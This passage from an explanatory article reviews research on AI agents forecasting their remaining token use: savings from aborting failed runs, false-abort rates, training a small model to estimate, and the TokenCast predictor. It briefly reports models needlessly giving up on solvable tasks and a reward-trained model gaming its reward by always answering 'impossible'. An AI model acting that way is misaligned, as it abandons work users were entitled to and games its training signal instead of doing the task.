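A developer could use these judgements by ending a run the first time the model answers "impossible". Lin and colleagues calculated how many tokens this would have saved on failed runs:

| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 55.7% |
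| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 27.9% | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The paper's headline saving of 28% to 64% includes Warehouse, where the researchers created the failures by setting targets that the recorded runs had missed. On the token tasks alone, savings ranged from 0% to 51%. GPT-5.2 saved 64.1% overall because it saved 90.9% on Warehouse, but it saved no more than 30.5% on any token task. Search-R1 runs were usually too short for a warning to save much. On SWE-bench, the rule would have stopped 44 of the 125 failed runs.

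Stopping can also end a run that would have succeeded, much as models gave up needlessly on some Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The reported false-abort rates across all four tasks were 2.2% for Opus, 2.8% for Gemini, 3.3% for Sonnet, 4.9% for Qwen and 6.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers estimate that stopping would lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Of the 562 false aborts, 545 came from Warehouse and none came from SWE-bench. GPT-5.2 made seven false aborts on Sokoban, which could have ended as many as seven of its 45 successful runs.

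The false-abort rates are probably too low. The paper defines them as a share of the estimates made during successful runs, and it lists 1,038 such estimates for Qwen on Sokoban. But Qwen solved only nine of those puzzles and averaged about 11 turns per run, so most of the 1,038 must come from failed runs. Excluding those estimates would raise the rate without changing the number of false aborts.

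### Training a small model to estimate

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make these estimates for a simpler version of Sokoban with one box. They had it imitate 794 correct answers, then rewarded it for good ranges and for correctly answering "impossible".

Imitation alone raised the model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% at judging whether a run could succeed. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn how to express it. But half of the test cases were possible and half impossible, so a model that always gave the same valid answer would have scored 50%. The untrained model probably scored so far below that because many of its answers were invalid. Training could have taught it both the format and the judgement, and we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

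The ranges depended heavily on the examples. The researchers built each example by adding a margin on either side of the true remainder:

| Training | Coverage | Median error of the range's midpoint | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 65.5% | 0.021 |
| Imitation, margin of 10% | 26.3% | 45.1% | 0.277 |
| Imitation, margin of 30% | 37.4% | 53.9% | 0.210 |
| The same 30% model after rewards | 46.8% | 28.2% | 0.264 |
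| Imitation, margin of 1,000 tokens | 96.8% | 182.7% | 0.073 |

The paper describes 47% coverage as the ceiling after training, but this figure is for one balance between coverage and width. A margin of 1,000 tokens produced 97% coverage, but the ranges were so wide that they were nearly useless for a budget of 2,500. The 30% model is better evidence of improvement because rewards raised its coverage and also roughly halved the error of its midpoint, which wider ranges alone would not do.

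Training with rewards didn't work without the imitation stage, because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward on half the cases without requiring a forecast.

Training worked better on Search-R1, where coverage reached 56.7% and the midpoint was typically within 8.8% of the true remainder. On SWE-bench, only about half of the trained model's answers had a valid format, and it gave no ranges that the researchers could score. Two other small models trained on Sokoban, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, learned to judge correctly in more than 70% of cases whether success was possible, but none of their ranges contained the true number.

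The training also transferred poorly. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, earned 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on their original task. Their coverage was 10.5% in the best case and zero in the other two. They had probably learned how long runs of their original task tend to be, which helps little with a different task.

### A statistical predictor as a comparison

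Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the record of a run contains enough information for a better forecast. Their predictor, TokenCast, consists of sets of decision trees trained on past runs. After each call, it uses measurements such as the size of the last input, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. It separately forecasts the next stretch of work and everything after it, then combines the two forecasts to account for repeated input. It doesn't use a language model, and its forecasts for a typical SWE-bench run take about 33 milliseconds in total.

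The researchers compared TokenCast with the agents' own forecasts. To get those forecasts during a run, they adapted the prompt that Bai and colleagues had used before a task began. The adapted prompt included the record of the run and its token usage. It also explained that the agent would reread retained text in later calls, which is the main reason totals grow so quickly.

At the start of SWE-bench tasks, TokenCast's average error was only slightly lower than GPT-5.4's (144,000 tokens against 152,000), and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama-3.2-3B beat TokenCast. Once the work was under way, TokenCast had a clear lead for every model. The table shows average errors in forecasting the remaining tokens after each call:

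| Model | Agent's forecast | Constant guess | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 126,000 | 130,000 | 80,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 122,000 | 133,000 | 88,700 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 132,200 | 151,000 | 69,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 158,400 | 177,000 | 106,200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 173,000 | 198,000 | 124,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 213,700 | 218,000 | 152,200 |

The constant guess is now the median number of tokens remaining in past runs, regardless of the stage the agent has reached. GPT-5.4's advantage over this guess shrank from 15% at the start to 3% during the run. Across the six models, the advantage shrank from 12–22% to 2–13%.

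### How much new evidence helped

GPT-5.4's average error fell from 152,000 tokens at the start to 126,000 during the run, but it also had fewer tokens left to predict, an average of 286,000 compared with 476,000 at the start. As a share of these averages, its error rose from 32% to 44%, while TokenCast's fell from 30% to 28%.

If an agent had only subtracted the tokens already used from its first forecast, its error would have stayed at 152,000, because a total that is 152,000 tokens too low makes every later remainder too low by the same amount. Replacing negative remainders with zero would have reduced the error somewhat. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have made some use of what happened during the run, though the zero correction might explain part of its improvement. TokenCast's error fell by 44%, which shows that the record contained much more useful information than GPT-5.4's forecasts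 reflected.

One reason may be that finishing a task takes many tokens even after the main problem is solved. In one run, GPT-5.4 repaired a bug, and its checks passed on call 15 of 21. It then used another 92,000 tokens, 38% of the total, to inspect its changes, prepare files and submit the result. In another run, Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document in its first call, but couldn't save the answer because the answer file already existed. It needed five more calls to replace the file and check its work. Each call read about 130,000 tokens, so the run used 787,000 in total.

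TokenCast raised its forecast for the second run from 526,000 to 835,000 tokens after the failed save. An agent that thought it had already answered the question might instead have expected to finish almost immediately. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Asking agents to predict how many calls remain, as well as how many tokens, would show whether they overlook these final steps.

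The agents' ranges improved more clearly than their single-number forecasts. In the repeated runs mentioned earlier, the coverage of GPT-5.4's 90% ranges rose from 52.7% at the start to 77.0% during the run, while their average width fell from 354,000 tokens to 232,000. TokenCast's ranges had 82.0% coverage at the start and 91.2% during the run but were much wider, at 752,000 and 379,000 tokens. The researchers had also adjusted TokenCast's ranges using other tasks with known outcomes, but had not adjusted the agents' ranges.

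### Trained and untrained forecasters

TokenCast learned from past runs of the same model on the same kind of task, while the agents received one long prompt with no examples of past totals. The comparison therefore shows that better forecasts were possible from the record, but it does not show that language models are unable to make them. The agents might have done better with a few completed runs in the prompt. GPT-5.4, Opus and Gemini also used their lowest available reasoning settings, and the researchers wrote the prompt for forecasts during a run themselves, so a different prompt might have worked better.

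Agents' own forecasts were more accurate than TokenCast's in a field TokenCast had not been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast on nine of the ten fields in LiveClawBench, a collection of agent tasks, and tested it on the tenth. During runs in that field, its error was 1.47 times that of the agents' own forecasts. The ratio fell to 0.91 when ten tasks from the new field were added to its training, and to 0.85 with 20. An agent's own forecast may therefore be the better choice for a new kind of work until a developer has collected a small number of completed runs.

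### What it costs to keep asking

Repeated forecasts during a run can use more tokens than they save. Ouyang and colleagues measured this by replaying 288 GPT-5.4 runs under seven token budgets. A forecast can save tokens by stopping a run once its expected total exceeds the budget, whereas a fixed budget alone would let the run use every token without finishing.

With a budget of 277,000 tokens, the average results per run were:

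| Method | Runs reaching their recorded end | Tokens for the work | Tokens for forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 59.7% | 210,400 | 0 | 210,400 |
| TokenCast | 59.7% | 165,000 | 0 | 165,000 |
| Agent's forecasts | 38.2% | 120,400 | 151,700 | 272,100 |

At every budget tested, the agent's forecasts led to fewer finished runs and higher total token use than a fixed budget did. TokenCast saved an average of 21.3% across the seven budgets without reducing the number of finished runs. Finished runs did not necessarily fix the bug, so these figures don't show how many correct solutions each method would have preserved.

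Lin and colleagues don't count the tokens used to get estimates when they report the savings from stopping failed runs. A developer could use fewer tokens by asking for estimates only every few calls, or after a failed test, but would then have fewer chances to catch a failing run early.
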